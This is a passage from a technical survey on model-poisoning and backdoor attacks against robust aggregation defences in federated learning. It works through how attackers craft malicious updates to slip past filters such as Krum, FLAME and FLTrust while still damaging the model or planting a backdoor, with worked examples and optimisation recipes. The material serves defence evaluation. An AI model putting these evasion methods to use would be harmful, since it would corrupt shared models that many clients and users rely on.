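The attacker substitutes this whole expression into Fang and colleagues' objective. The attacker's updates appear in the directions $e_i$ and in the scores in the numerator and denominator, so the objective accounts for the lower score an update gets when it turns away from the server's update.

Suppose nine honest clients all agree exactly with the server and one malicious client sends an update at an angle to theirs. A step-by-step attacker would need only a positive trust score. An update at 89° gets one, but its weight is so small that it slows the model's progress in the honest direction by less than 0.2%. An update at 10° gets almost full weight but also slows progress by less than 0.2%, because it points in nearly the same direction as the honest updates. The most damaging angle is about 61°, which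 slows progress by 2.6%. An attacker who aimed only to pass a threshold on the trust score would have no reason to choose that angle.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the error rate on handwritten digits was 4% when 60% of clients were malicious and used this objective, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. An attacker with the correct objective may still fail to find its maximum, so the result also depends on the search.

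For FLAME, Fang and colleagues' objective becomes

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_m} \; s^\top\!\left(a - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i \in B} u_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)\right)$$

where $u_i$ stands for $v_i$ if client $i$ is malicious. The admitted set $B$, its size $L$ and the clipping length $S_t$ all depend on the malicious updates. FLAME's noise is missing because it averages out to zero in this objective. It does not average out in a distance. With $\lambda$ = 0.001 and ten million parameters, the noise vector is typically about $3.2\,S_t$ long, more than three times the length of any clipped update. An attacker maximising distance would then be rewarded for raising $S_t$ simply because the noise grows. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring the distance before the noise. For a backdoor, the noise does matter, and the attacker should average the loss over many draws.

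The step-by-step attack on FLAME by Yang and colleagues looks quite different. They hold that breaking such defences "reduces to" getting malicious clients past the clipping and filtering. The attacker starts from a backdoored update $g$ and moves it towards an average honest update $b$:

$$g + \gamma(b - g)$$

The attack rescales the result to the length of $g$ and looks for the smallest $\gamma$ at which the update's cosine distance from every honest update is at most the largest cosine distance between any two honest updates. This optimisation problem does not include the final aggregate. Its constraints also do not exactly match the defence. FLAME's clustering algorithm has no such distance limit, and FLAME clips at $S_t$, whereas the attack's length limit, as printed, is $|S_t - \lVert w_t \rVert|$. The attack still succeeded in most of the paper's tests, but solving this problem does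 not show whether a more harmful update was available.

Backdoor attacks have a step-by-step version as well. Zhang and colleagues give the loss that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used to get past anomaly detection:

$$\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term covers the attacker's training task, and the second penalises a model that looks unusual, for example by cosine distance. The attacker evaluates both on its own local model before aggregation, so a low value is a poor indication of how much of the backdoor remains after the server combines the updates.

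Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use both approaches. They attack the median and the trimmed mean through their output, but for Multi-Krum they maximise $\gamma$ on condition that the server selects all $m$ malicious updates. They use the same condition for Bulyan, whose first stage selects updates in the same way, and argue that the second stage cannot remove malicious updates that are distributed so much like honest ones. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the second stage can still reduce an attack's effect. Their attack on Krum raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 14% to 80%, but the same attack raised it only to 38% against Bulyan. An attack with an objective computed on Bulyan's output might raise it further.

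### Surviving a step and changing the result

A malicious update that the server accepts may have almost no effect. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, trained a digit classifier with 50 clients, ten of which always trained on wrong labels. Plain averaging reached a mean accuracy of 72.8%, but results varied widely between runs. A second rule also accepted every malicious update but weighted clients by a trust score based on their past and present behaviour. It reached 98.4%. Adding a filter that rejected 95.8% of the malicious updates left accuracy at 98.4%.

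With very uneven data, the filter made the model slightly worse. It rejected 88.6% of malicious updates but also 23.1% of honest ones, and accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 96.4% for trust weighting that rejected nothing. Ranking these two defences by how many malicious updates they let through would put the less accurate one first. Shrestha and Joshi tested only label flipping, in which the attacker does not try to earn trust, so these figures do not show how well trust weighting would work against an adaptive attack.

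Staying below a clipping limit can also weaken an attack. Yang and colleagues attacked centred clipping, which they describe as shortening every update to at most a fixed length and then averaging. Their attack keeps malicious updates within the limit because clipping then leaves them unchanged. They also tested updates that exceeded the limit, as might happen if an attacker guessed it wrongly. With a limit of 10 and 20% malicious clients, updates within the limit lowered accuracy on small pictures of clothing from 84% to 40%, while an attacker who assumed a limit of 100 lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-10, a single malicious client out of 50 lowered accuracy from 66% to 64% by staying within the limit and to 10% by exceeding it.

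This is probably because the attacker builds its update by adding a harmful vector to an honest one. The longer the harmful vector, the less the honest one affects the update's direction, and the server shortens the update to the same length anyway. The advantage did not appear in every case. With 10% malicious clients on the clothing pictures, accuracy was 58% within the limit and 59% beyond it.

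An attack can depend on malicious updates that the server never selects. In Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum, 20 of 100 clients are malicious. One sends the update that the attacker wants Krum to choose, and the other 19 send almost identical copies. Krum keeps only one update, so at least 19 malicious updates never reach the aggregate. The attack still needs the copies because Krum chooses the update closest to its 78 nearest neighbours, and the copies make 19 of those distances close to zero for the attacker's update.

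An update can even pass a test by being extreme. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence that computes a robust aggregate with and without each update, and rejects the updates whose inclusion most harms the model on clean validation data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated this test with enormous updates. The robust rule inside the test discards all of them whether or not the tested one is included, so none appears to do harm. In their experiments, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. That outcome requires a last step that lets enormous values through, such as a plain average. In Fang and colleagues' version, the server applies a robust rule again after the rejections, and a trimmed mean that cuts enough values would remove the enormous ones.

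### An example with ten clients

A two-step defence applied to a single parameter shows how these effects combine. Eight honest clients send 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1.0, 1.02, 1.1, 1.25 and 1.48. Two attackers want the result to be as low as possible. Step 1 drops every value more than 1.0 from the median. Step 2 recomputes the median, keeps the six values nearest to it and averages them.

| Attackers send | Attackers' values that pass step 1 | Median in step 2 | Attackers' values that step 2 keeps | Result |
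|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.01 | – | 1.003 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.003 |
| 0.76 and 0.76 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.923 |
| 0.66 and 0.66 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.905 |
| 0.66 and −5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.003 |

Two zeros pass step 1 because each lies 0.95 from the median, but step 2 keeps six honest values that are nearer, so the result does not change. Two values of 0.76 lower the average by replacing the honest 0.75 and 1.25 among the six. Two values of 0.66 lower it further, even though step 2 keeps only one of them, because that one replaces 1.25 and the honest 0.75, which is also low, stays in.

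The attack needs the second 0.66, even though step 2 discards it, because that value passes step 1 and lowers the median. If the second attacker sent −5 instead, step 1 would drop it, and the median of the nine remaining values would be 1.0 instead of 0.95. The first attacker's 0.66 would then be 0.34 from the median, further than both 0.75 and 1.25, so step 2 would leave it out and the result would return to 1.003.

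If the attacker counts only the values that pass step 1, then 0, 0.76 and 0.66 look equally good. If it counts the values that reach the final average, it chooses 0.76. It has to compute the result to find that 0.66 is better, and that sending two values just above 0.65 brings the result down towards a limit of about 0.903. At 0.64 the result jumps back to 1.003, because 1.25 is then nearer to the median than 0.64 is.

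The attackers do not need unusual values. If both attackers copy the honest client that sent 0.75, step 2 keeps two of the three identical values and the result is 0.920, lower than with 0.76. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the mimic attack, in which the attacker repeats one honest client's update and so gives that client too much influence. No test of a single update can distinguish the copy from the original.

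A different last step would change the best attack. Suppose the server replaced both steps with a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. Without attackers, the result would be 1.005. If the attackers send any two values below 0.5, the trimmed mean discards both, along with the honest 1.25 and 1.48, and the result falls to 0.878. This is more damage than the attackers could do to the two-step defence, even though the trimmed mean discards every malicious value. Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean works this way, placing all malicious values beyond the honest extreme.

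### When the two kinds of objective coincide

Krum is the simplest case in which passing the test and damaging the result amount to the same thing. If it selects the malicious update $v$, the final aggregate is $v$. Fang and colleagues restrict the attacker to $v = -\lambda s$, a step of size $\lambda$ against the honest direction in each of the $d$ parameters. Their objective is then

$$s^\top(a - v) = s^\top a + \lambda d$$

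The attacker cannot change the first term, so it maximises the damage by finding the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects $v$. The same holds for Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's distance, which grows in proportion to $\gamma$ once they have fixed the direction.

More generally, the two objectives have the same solution if increasing the quantity that the step-by-step attacker maximises always increases the damage once an update has passed, and if rejected updates have no effect on the result. A filter followed by an average can violate the first condition when the number of survivors varies. Suppose the server averages ten updates. Four malicious survivors that each deviate by 1 unit move the average by 0.4, while three that each deviate by 1.5 units move it by 0.45. Requiring all four to survive, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr do for Multi-Krum, would rule out the stronger attack. Any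 step that uses a median, a ranking or distances between clients can violate the second condition, because a rejected update may already have affected how the server treated the others.

To check whether a defence calls for an end-to-end objective, an evaluator can change one malicious update at a time and recompute the final aggregate. If changing an update that the server rejects still changes the aggregate, the evaluator needs an end-to-end objective.

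### Attacks from inside the accepted region

Some recent attacks target the region of updates that a defence accepts. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi et al., AAAI 2026) argues that updates inside this region can still ruin the model if small errors accumulate over many rounds. The paper distinguishes hard boundaries, outside which the server ignores an update, from soft and semi-soft ones, outside which it only reduces the update's weight.

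Their boundary-adaptive attack, BAPerturb, first chooses a base update for each malicious client. It takes the last update that the server sent out as an estimate $r$ of the centre of the accepted region. For hard boundaries it then solves

$$\min_{v_1,\dots,v_m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(1 - \cos(v_i, r) + \gamma \lVert v_i - r \rVert\Big)$$

subject to $\cos(v_i, r) \ge \cos\theta_{\min}$ and $\lVert v_i - r \rVert \ge M$. The sum and the first constraint keep the update close to the centre, and the second constraint stops it from becoming harmless by reaching the centre. The attacker then perturbs the base update by flipping the signs of some parameters. The objective contains no measure of the final aggregate, so this is a step-by-step attack. The harm comes from the minimum distance $M$ and the sign flips.

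Zhao and colleagues tested BAPerturb against 13 aggregation rules. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 clients and randomly selected a tenth of them each round. The error rate reached 90%, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes, under seven of the rules, including Bulyan, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. The best of the six earlier attacks they compared reached only 27% against FoolsGold. The central claim that an acceptable-looking update can do severe damage therefore holds for many defences.

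BAPerturb was weak against other defences. Against FLAME, it produced an error rate of 18%, compared with 14% for random updates and 77% for FedPerturb, an earlier attack that alters only some of the parameters. Against RoseAgg, a defence aimed at colluding clients, BAPerturb produced an error rate of 20%, while an earlier attack reached 44%. Against Multi-Krum, two earlier attacks reduced the model to random guessing, while BAPerturb produced an error rate of 46%.

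The FLAME result may be related to how the paper classifies defences. Zhao and colleagues count FLAME as a soft boundary, in the same group as plain averaging, but that single label doesn't describe both of its steps, since its filter discards whole updates before the server clips the rest. The error rate alone is also not enough to determine whether FLAME rejected the malicious updates or accepted them and limited their effect. Recording which updates passed the filter and how far the final aggregate moved would distinguish these two cases.

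The attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) partly accounts for the final aggregate. The attacker combines a malicious objective with a camouflage loss that keeps its updates within the accepted region. It estimates from each new model whether its update was included, then adjusts the camouflage. This feedback reflects the whole defence, including steps that the attacker does not know about. But it measures only whether updates are included. In the ten-client example, an attacker that tried to get both its values included would choose 0.76 and miss the stronger attack at 0.66.

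## Searching for the strongest update by simulating the defence

A full-information attacker can look for a strong update by running a copy of the whole defence on many candidates. The simplest method is a line search: the attacker fixes a harmful direction $p$, tries many sizes $\gamma$ and sends the update that does the most damage. Candidates usually have the form

$$v(\gamma) = b + \gamma p$$

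where $b$ is again the mean of the honest updates. For each $\gamma$, the attacker gives every malicious client the update $v(\gamma)$, runs all the steps of the defence on the malicious and honest updates together, and computes the objective on the result. This requires no training, so the attacker can afford many candidates. A backdoor objective costs more, because the attacker must also test each resulting model on inputs containing the trigger.

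The earlier example has four honest updates with mean (1.05, 0.45). Here the filter (distance limit 3) runs before the clipping (length limit 1.5), and one attacker searches in the direction opposite to the mean, with $p$ of length 1. As $\gamma$ grows to 2.64, the average shrinks to (0.56, 0.24). It stays there until $\gamma$ reaches 3.07, because clipping removes any extra length. Beyond 3.07, the filter discards the malicious update and the average returns to (1.05, 0.45). An attacker who is slightly unsure of the honest updates should keep $\gamma$ near 2.64, since a larger value does no more damage and risks rejection.

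The search finds the best update along only one line, so the result depends on the direction chosen. For untargeted poisoning, the attacker can try each of the three directions that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed. For a backdoor, the attacker can train an update $g$ on poisoned data and set $p = g - b$. Then $\gamma = 0$ gives the honest mean $b$, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the full backdoored update $g$.

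A line search also changes all parameters by one shared factor. In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) divide the parameters into groups and choose a separate factor for each. They report that, across eight defences, their attack, Faker, reduced accuracy 1.1 to 9 times as much as two attacks that use a shared factor.

An attacker who cannot see the honest updates can estimate them by training its own clients honestly, then run the simulation on those estimates. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker in Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum adjusts the size of the crafted update until Krum selects it over the estimates. If no size works, the attacker adds more copies of the crafted update.

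### Bisection and its assumption

Bisection needs few tests to find the largest update that a defence accepts. The attacker starts with a size that the defence accepts and one that it rejects, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the outcome changes. Ten tests narrow the answer to 1/1,024 of the starting range, whereas an evenly spaced grid would need about a thousand tests for the same precision.

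The method assumes that the defence switches from accepting updates to rejecting them only once along the line, and that damage grows with size up to that point. In the ten-client example, bisecting on whether values pass the first step would lead the attacker to values that the second step ignores. Bisecting on whether the final result changes would work in that example.

Uneven data can break the assumption that acceptance changes only once. Suppose nine honest clients send values evenly spaced from 0.8 to 1.2, and three honest clients with rare data send −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1. The honest mean is 0.5. A filter keeps every value that has at least two others within 0.4 of it, and the server averages the values that remain. One attacker searches downwards from the mean. The filter accepts its value down to 0.45, rejects it between 0.45 and −0.6, and accepts it again from −0.6 to −1.4, because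 at least two of the rare clients' values are within 0.4 of it.

If the attacker bisects between 0.5 and −3.5, the filter rejects −1.5, −0.5 and 0, and the attacker eventually settles on 0.45. This lowers the average only from 0.5 to 0.496. A grid with steps of 0.25 includes −1.25, which the filter accepts and which lowers the average to 0.365.

A grid search is therefore safer than bisection when the defence clusters updates, when clients' data are uneven, or when a larger update doesn't always do more damage. It can still miss an accepted region narrower than the grid spacing. A sensible compromise is to run a coarse grid first, then search more finely around the best few points, using bisection only between neighbouring points where the outcome changes.

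A grid search takes too much computation when malicious clients send different updates. With five malicious clients and 20 sizes for each, there are 3.2 million combinations, so testing a few thousand random ones is more practical. If the defence is random, the attacker should compare all candidates on the same set of simulated draws. Otherwise it may pick a candidate that scored best only because its draws were favourable.

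### Min-Max and Min-Sum for an unknown rule

Without knowing the aggregation rule, an attacker cannot simulate it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks use the spread of the honest updates instead. Both maximise $\gamma$ subject to a limit on distance, which *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) describes clearly. Min-Max requires that the malicious update be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

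$$\max_i \lVert v(\gamma) - u_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances to the largest such sum for any honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert v(\gamma) - u_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the honest clients only. Bisection works for both attacks because the honest mean always satisfies both limits and the left-hand sides are convex in $\gamma$, so the permitted values of $\gamma$ form a single interval.

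Min-Sum does not even need a search. For any vector $v$ and $h$ honest updates with mean $b$,

$$\sum_i \lVert v - u_i \rVert^2 = h \lVert v - b \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert b - u_i \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every $v$, including the honest updates, so it cancels from both sides of the limit. Min-Sum therefore places the malicious update exactly as far from the honest mean as the most distant honest update is.

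Implementers should check which formula they are using. Zhang and colleagues describe this limit correctly in words, but their equation sums the distances between all pairs of honest updates. With 16 honest clients at similar distances from one another, that limit would be about 16 times as large. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses both attacks as standard tests, but it describes Min-Sum as maximising the sum of distances to the other malicious updates, which is a different problem.

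Both attacks can be weak. In the four-client example, with $p$ opposite to the mean, Min-Max permits $\gamma = 0.11$ and Min-Sum permits $\gamma = 0.21$. The honest mean has length 1.14, so the malicious updates still point in the honest direction, at about 90% and 81% of its length. They would shrink a plain average only slightly. *FedReview* (2024) finds that both attacks are also ineffective in practice when clients train for many steps before sending an update, even if the server has no defence, because the permitted $\gamma$ is too small to cancel the honest updates.

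The attacks become dangerous when honest updates differ from their mean by more than the mean's own length, which is more likely with uneven data. Zhang and colleagues' results on handwritten digits fit this explanation. With FedSGD, Min-Max lowered accuracy, averaged over the defences, from 96.9% to 87.2% on IID data and from 93.7% to 27.6% on non-IID data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report accuracy losses 1.5 to 60 times as large as those from earlier attacks. But neither limit involves the final aggregate, so an evaluator who knows the defence should use the two attacks only as a baseline.

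### Three attacks on single defences

Fenaux and colleagues show that attackers need little searching to defeat some defences. In the revised 2026 version of their paper, they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They divided the training images equally and at random among 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Full-information attackers controlled one, two, four or eight of these clients and planted a backdoor triggered by a small pattern. An attack counted as successful if its average success rate over three runs exceeded 50%.

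The attacks search in the direction of the backdoor for the largest update that the defence still accepts. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients with which each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Malicious update | What the attacker must know besides the rule | Malicious clients | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Mixture of the backdoored update and the honest mean | Honest updates | 1 of 20 | 97.34% |
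| Clipping | Backdoored update scaled to the limit | The limit | 1 of 20 | 90.49% |
| Median-of-means | Backdoored update scaled up | Nothing | 2 of 20 | 99.81% |

Against Krum, the attacker sends $\alpha g + (1-\alpha) b$, where $g$ is the mean of the malicious clients' backdoored updates. It uses bisection, with ten halvings, to find the largest $\alpha$ at which Krum selects this update. If the attacker controls several clients, they all send the same update, which improves their Krum scores.

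An earlier version of the paper estimated $\alpha$ with a formula instead of bisection. With that formula, $\alpha$ was between 0.4 and 0.6, and Krum selected the single malicious update in every round. Ordinary accuracy was higher and training steadier than under Krum with no attacker. Krum normally passes on one client's update, whereas the malicious update contained roughly half of the honest average. A server that checked only for falling accuracy would not have detected the attack.

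Bisection suits Krum here because the honest mean is close to all the honest updates when data are IID, and moving the malicious update away from that mean usually worsens its score. With non-IID data, bisection may not find the largest accepted $\alpha$, but it may still find one large enough for the attack to work. One malicious client also broke Krum in Fenaux and colleagues' non-IID test.

An attacker does not need to search for the strongest update against clipping. It scales its backdoored update to the clipping limit, because a shorter update would have less effect and the server would cut a longer one back to the same vector. It can do this without seeing the honest updates. Ordinary accuracy remained at 87.9%. With eight malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded at every clipping limit that Fenaux and colleagues tried. Tighter limits delayed it and reduced accuracy by up to 20%.

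Median-of-means divides the clients into random groups, separately for each layer of the model, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. Suppose five groups have averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and an attacker wants a lower value. If the attacker is in the group at 1.2 and sends an enormous negative number, that group's average becomes the lowest and the median moves from 1.0 to 0.9. A more extreme number has no additional effect. If a second attacker does the same in the group at 1.1, the median falls to 0.8.

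The shift in each parameter is small, but the attack pushes many parameters in the harmful direction at once. With one malicious client, the success rate was only 5.9%. Fenaux and colleagues also repeated the random grouping ten times and averaged the medians, but this made almost no difference. The success rate was 4.2% with one malicious client and 99.8% with two. The type of trigger mattered more. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image, two malicious clients reached a success rate of 78% against ordinary median-of-means.

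In these attacks, the attacker chooses the size of the update but takes its direction from ordinary backdoor training. Their success shows that each of the three defences is weak on its own. A failure of the same method would be less informative, because an update in another direction might have worked.

### FLTrust and its adaptive test

By contrast, Cao and colleagues tested their defence, FLTrust, by attacking its scoring, removal of negative scores, rescaling and weighted averaging together, using the end-to-end objective described earlier. They assumed that the attacker knew every honest update and the server's own update.

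They did not use a line search. Since FLTrust ignores an update's length, they searched over directions, represented by vectors of length 1. They considered the exact gradient of the objective $h$ impractical to compute and estimated it by trial. For a malicious direction $e$, they drew a random vector $z$ and calculated

$$\nabla h(e) \approx \frac{h(e + \delta z) - h(e)}{\delta}\, z$$

with $\delta = 0.005$. They moved $e$ a small step along this estimate and rescaled it to length 1. The search began with Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean. It made ten steps for one malicious client while holding the others fixed, went on to the next client, and passed through all of them ten times.

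With 20% malicious clients and 100 clean examples on the server, FLTrust had the following error rates.

| Task | No attack | Trimmed-mean attack (the starting point) | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, IID | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Handwritten digits, non-IID | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Clothing pictures | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Activity from phone sensors | 4% | 5% | 5% |
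| Tissue images | 10% | 13% | 13% |

Cao and colleagues concluded that FLTrust was robust to adaptive attacks, even with 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the task. But the adaptive attack did no better than the attack it started from on any of the six tasks. Either the starting attack was already close to the best possible, or the search missed a better one.

The search may have missed the strongest update, because it tried only 100 random directions for each malicious client, while the digit classifier has over 100,000 parameters. It was also harder than necessary, because the objective depends on each malicious direction only through its cosine with the server's update and its inner product with the vector $s$ of honest signs. The best direction must therefore lie in the plane that contains the server's update and $s$. If all malicious clients send the same update, searching a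 grid over one angle is enough.

A better search might still have failed, because FLTrust has a real structural strength. If at least one client has a positive score, the final aggregate satisfies

$$u_0^\top A(U) = \lVert u_0 \rVert^2 \, \frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)^2}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)} > 0$$

where $u_0$ is the server's update and $c_i$ is client $i$'s cosine with it. However many clients are malicious, they cannot make the model move against the server's update. If all honest clients agree exactly with the server and 60% of clients are malicious, the most damaging angle is about 67° and slows progress by 23%. That is a nuisance, but training continues.

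This protection depends on how accurate the server's update is. Suppose that update is 60° away from the direction of honest training. A malicious update 60° from the server's update on the other side gets a score of 0.5, yet it is 120° from the honest direction and pushes the model backwards. Cao and colleagues tested their defence with biased server data. When 60% of the server's clothing pictures came from one class, the error rate was 15% without an attack, 21% with the trimmed-mean attack and 90% with the adaptive attack. For tissue images, the rates were 13%, 20% and 89%.

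So the search could find strong attacks when the defence was weak enough. It also broke a variant of FLTrust that included the server's own update in the average, raising the error rate on non-IID digits to 94%, compared with 10% for the trimmed-mean attack. These successes make the negative result for standard FLTrust more credible, but a stronger attack may still exist, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

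Later attacks concentrated on the angle. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) modifies existing attacks so that malicious updates are at least as close to the server's update as honest ones. FLTrust then gives them more weight than honest updates, and the paper reports that the modified attacks evade the defence. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) also found that its malicious updates kept large trust scores in many rounds, so the damage accumulated. Wang and colleagues attacked FLTrust and other defences with Faker. They point out that very different updates can have the same cosine similarity, because a single number cannot determine the values of many parameters.

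FLTrust remains strong against attacks that do not exploit this. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it had the highest average accuracy under model poisoning of all 17 defences, at 92.0% on handwritten digits and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested it with ten clients and poisoned training data, and the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero until every client was malicious. FLTrust achieved this by giving malicious updates less weight, as honest clients' scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients' 0.16 to 0.29. Every client had a positive score in every round, so no update was removed for a negative score. An attacker who writes its update directly and knows the server's update can choose a score above the honest average, since an angle of 60° between the two updates gives 0.5.

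## Training an update to satisfy several steps at once

A line search adjusts an update after training. It can change the update's size or mix it with honest updates, but it cannot move a backdoor to different parameters. An attacker can move the backdoor by adding the defence's tests to the loss that the malicious clients train on, so that training strengthens the backdoor while keeping the update acceptable to the defence. Combining the backdoor and several tests in a single loss is difficult because the tests may use measures of very different sizes.

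### One loss with a fixed weight

The standard method is the weighted loss that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used against anomaly detection and called constrain-and-scale:

$$\alpha L_{\text{class}}(w) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the attacker's own model, and the first term covers both ordinary and backdoored examples. In the image experiments, the attacker replaced 20 of the 64 examples in each batch with backdoored ones. It lowered its learning rate during training and stopped early if the loss on backdoored examples became small enough. It then multiplied the resulting update by a scaling factor and sent it to the server. A measure that depends on the update's length can therefore be low during training but exceed the server's limit after scaling.

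If the server checks only length, the attacker can leave out the anomaly term, train freely and scale the update to the limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this train-and-scale. An attacker who does not know the limit can train several honest models and assume the limit is near the length of the longest resulting update, since the server has to accept most honest clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the weighted loss did better than train-and-scale when the server compared each model's direction with that of the previous shared model.

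A length limit can also act as a hard constraint during training. Sun and colleagues kept the update shorter than $M/\beta$, so it stayed within $M$ after the attacker multiplied it by $\beta$. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) combines model replacement with projected gradient descent, in which the attacker repeatedly moves its model back to the nearest point within the permitted distance. Neither method needs a weight, but few other tests allow such a simple correction. Defences also check properties other than length. Yang and colleagues tried the attack from *Attack of the Tails* on MDAM, which averages the $n-m$ updates that lie closest together. The backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1%, compared with 80% for their own attack.

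The weighted loss can handle any measure that has a gradient, but the attacker has to find the right $\alpha$. Suppose one number $x$ describes how unusual the update is, the attacker's main loss is $(1-x)^2$, and the server rejects anything above 0.50. Minimising $\alpha(1-x)^2 + (1-\alpha)x$ gives

$$x = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $x$ is exactly at the limit. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $x$ is 0.67 and the server rejects the update. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $x$ is 0.25 and the attacker loses much of the backdoor unnecessarily. If the limit falls to 0.40 in the next round, the attacker needs $\alpha = 0.45$, so it has to search again.

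With several measures, one weight may not be enough. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that if the measures are just added together, those with small values have too little influence on training. Suppose the limits are 0.50 for cosine distance and 12 for length, and the attacker penalises the sum of the two excesses. An update with a cosine distance of 0.56 and an acceptable length gets a penalty of 0.06. An update with an acceptable direction and a length of 12.1 gets 0.10. Training therefore favours the first update, even though it exceeds its limit by 12% and a filter would discard it. The second exceeds its limit by less than 1%, and clipping would barely change it.

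A plain weighted loss also keeps reducing a measure that is already within its limit. This weakens the backdoor and may make the update suspiciously close to the others.

### From weights to limits

Krauß and colleagues' method, AutoAdapt, replaces the fixed weight with limits. The attacker first trains honest models on its own clients' data, computes each of the defence's measures for them, and takes the lowest and highest values as the permitted range. It needs at least two honest models and has to recompute the ranges every round. If a measure $q$ ranges from 0.45 to 0.50, the attacker writes two inequality constraints:

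$$q - 0.50 \le 0, \qquad 0.45 - q \le 0$$

Let $h$ be the left-hand side of such a constraint and $f$ the attacker's loss on ordinary and backdoored examples. Dividing the weighted loss by $\alpha$ gives $f + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}L_{\text{anomaly}}$, so a fixed $\alpha$ sets a fixed price on being unusual. The penalty method charges only for violations and raises the price gradually:

$$f + \frac{c}{2}\max(0, h)^2$$

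In the one-number example with a limit of 0.50, the minimum is at $x = 0.583$ for $c = 10$, 0.510 for $c = 100$ and 0.501 for $c = 1000$. The minimum always stays slightly above the limit, because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit and cannot balance the slope of the backdoor loss there. Raising $c$ further makes the loss so steep that an ordinary training step can overshoot the minimum.

The augmented Lagrangian, an established method for constrained optimisation, avoids this by adding a term with an adjustable weight $\mu$, called a multiplier. For a constraint that must equal zero, the loss is

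$$f + \mu h + \frac{c}{2}h^2$$

and after each step $\mu$ increases by $ch$. The strength $c$ (Krauß and colleagues' $\alpha_{al}$) can then stay fixed.

An inequality leaves room to spare, which a slack variable $s^2 \ge 0$ can take up, so that $h + s^2 = 0$. Completing the square gives

$$\mu(h+s^2) + \frac{c}{2}(h+s^2)^2 = \frac{1}{2c}\Big[\big(\mu + c(h+s^2)\big)^2 - \mu^2\Big]$$

The value of $s^2$ that minimises this is $\max(0, -\mu/c - h)$. Substituting it turns $\mu + c(h+s^2)$ into $\max(0, \mu + ch)$. With one multiplier for each constraint $h_j$, the attacker's loss becomes

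$$f + \frac{1}{2c}\sum_j \Big[\max(0, \mu_j + c h_j)^2 - \mu_j^2\Big]$$

In the one-number example with $c = 10$, alternating between minimising this loss and updating the multiplier gives $x$ = 0.583, 0.514 and 0.502. The multiplier approaches 1, the same relative weight that $\alpha = 0.5$ gives in the weighted loss, so the attacker finds the right weight without sweeping over $\alpha$.

### Resetting the multiplier

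The standard update for an inequality constraint is $\mu \leftarrow \max(0, \mu + ch)$. AutoAdapt uses this update only while the constraint is violated, and sets $\mu$ to zero as soon as $h$ is negative. The table shows an example for one constraint with an upper limit of 0.50 and $c = 10$.

| Measured value | Violation $h$ | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.6 |
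| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the standard update, the multiplier would fall only to 0.7 in the last row. The upper limit's penalty would then keep pushing the value down from 0.49, which is already acceptable, to 0.43, where $0.7 + 10(0.43 - 0.50) = 0$. If there is also a lower limit of 0.45, its penalty pushes the value up once it falls below 0.45. Ignoring the backdoor loss, the two penalties balance at 0.44, outside the permitted range. The reset prevents this by removing the upper limit's penalty while the value is inside the range.

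Krauß and colleagues justify the reset with a condition from optimisation theory, under which a constraint met with room to spare has a multiplier of zero at the best solution. During training, however, the model has not yet reached that solution. The standard update would also correct the overshoot in this example after another step, so the reset is a practical shortcut rather than a mathematical necessity. Its drawback is that if the backdoor keeps pushing the value towards its limit, the attacker discards a nearly correct multiplier and has to build it up again after the next violation. In one of the paper's training runs, the value drifted back over its upper limit about three epochs (passes through the training data) after the constraints took effect, and the penalty then brought it back down.

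AutoAdapt keeps the model with the fewest violations found so far, breaking ties by the smallest total penalty. The attacker can also train on a slightly narrower range than the real one, such as 0.42 to 0.48 instead of 0.40 to 0.50, and use the real range only to choose which model to send. Krauß and colleagues switch off momentum during constrained training because it could carry a value across the range and out the other side.

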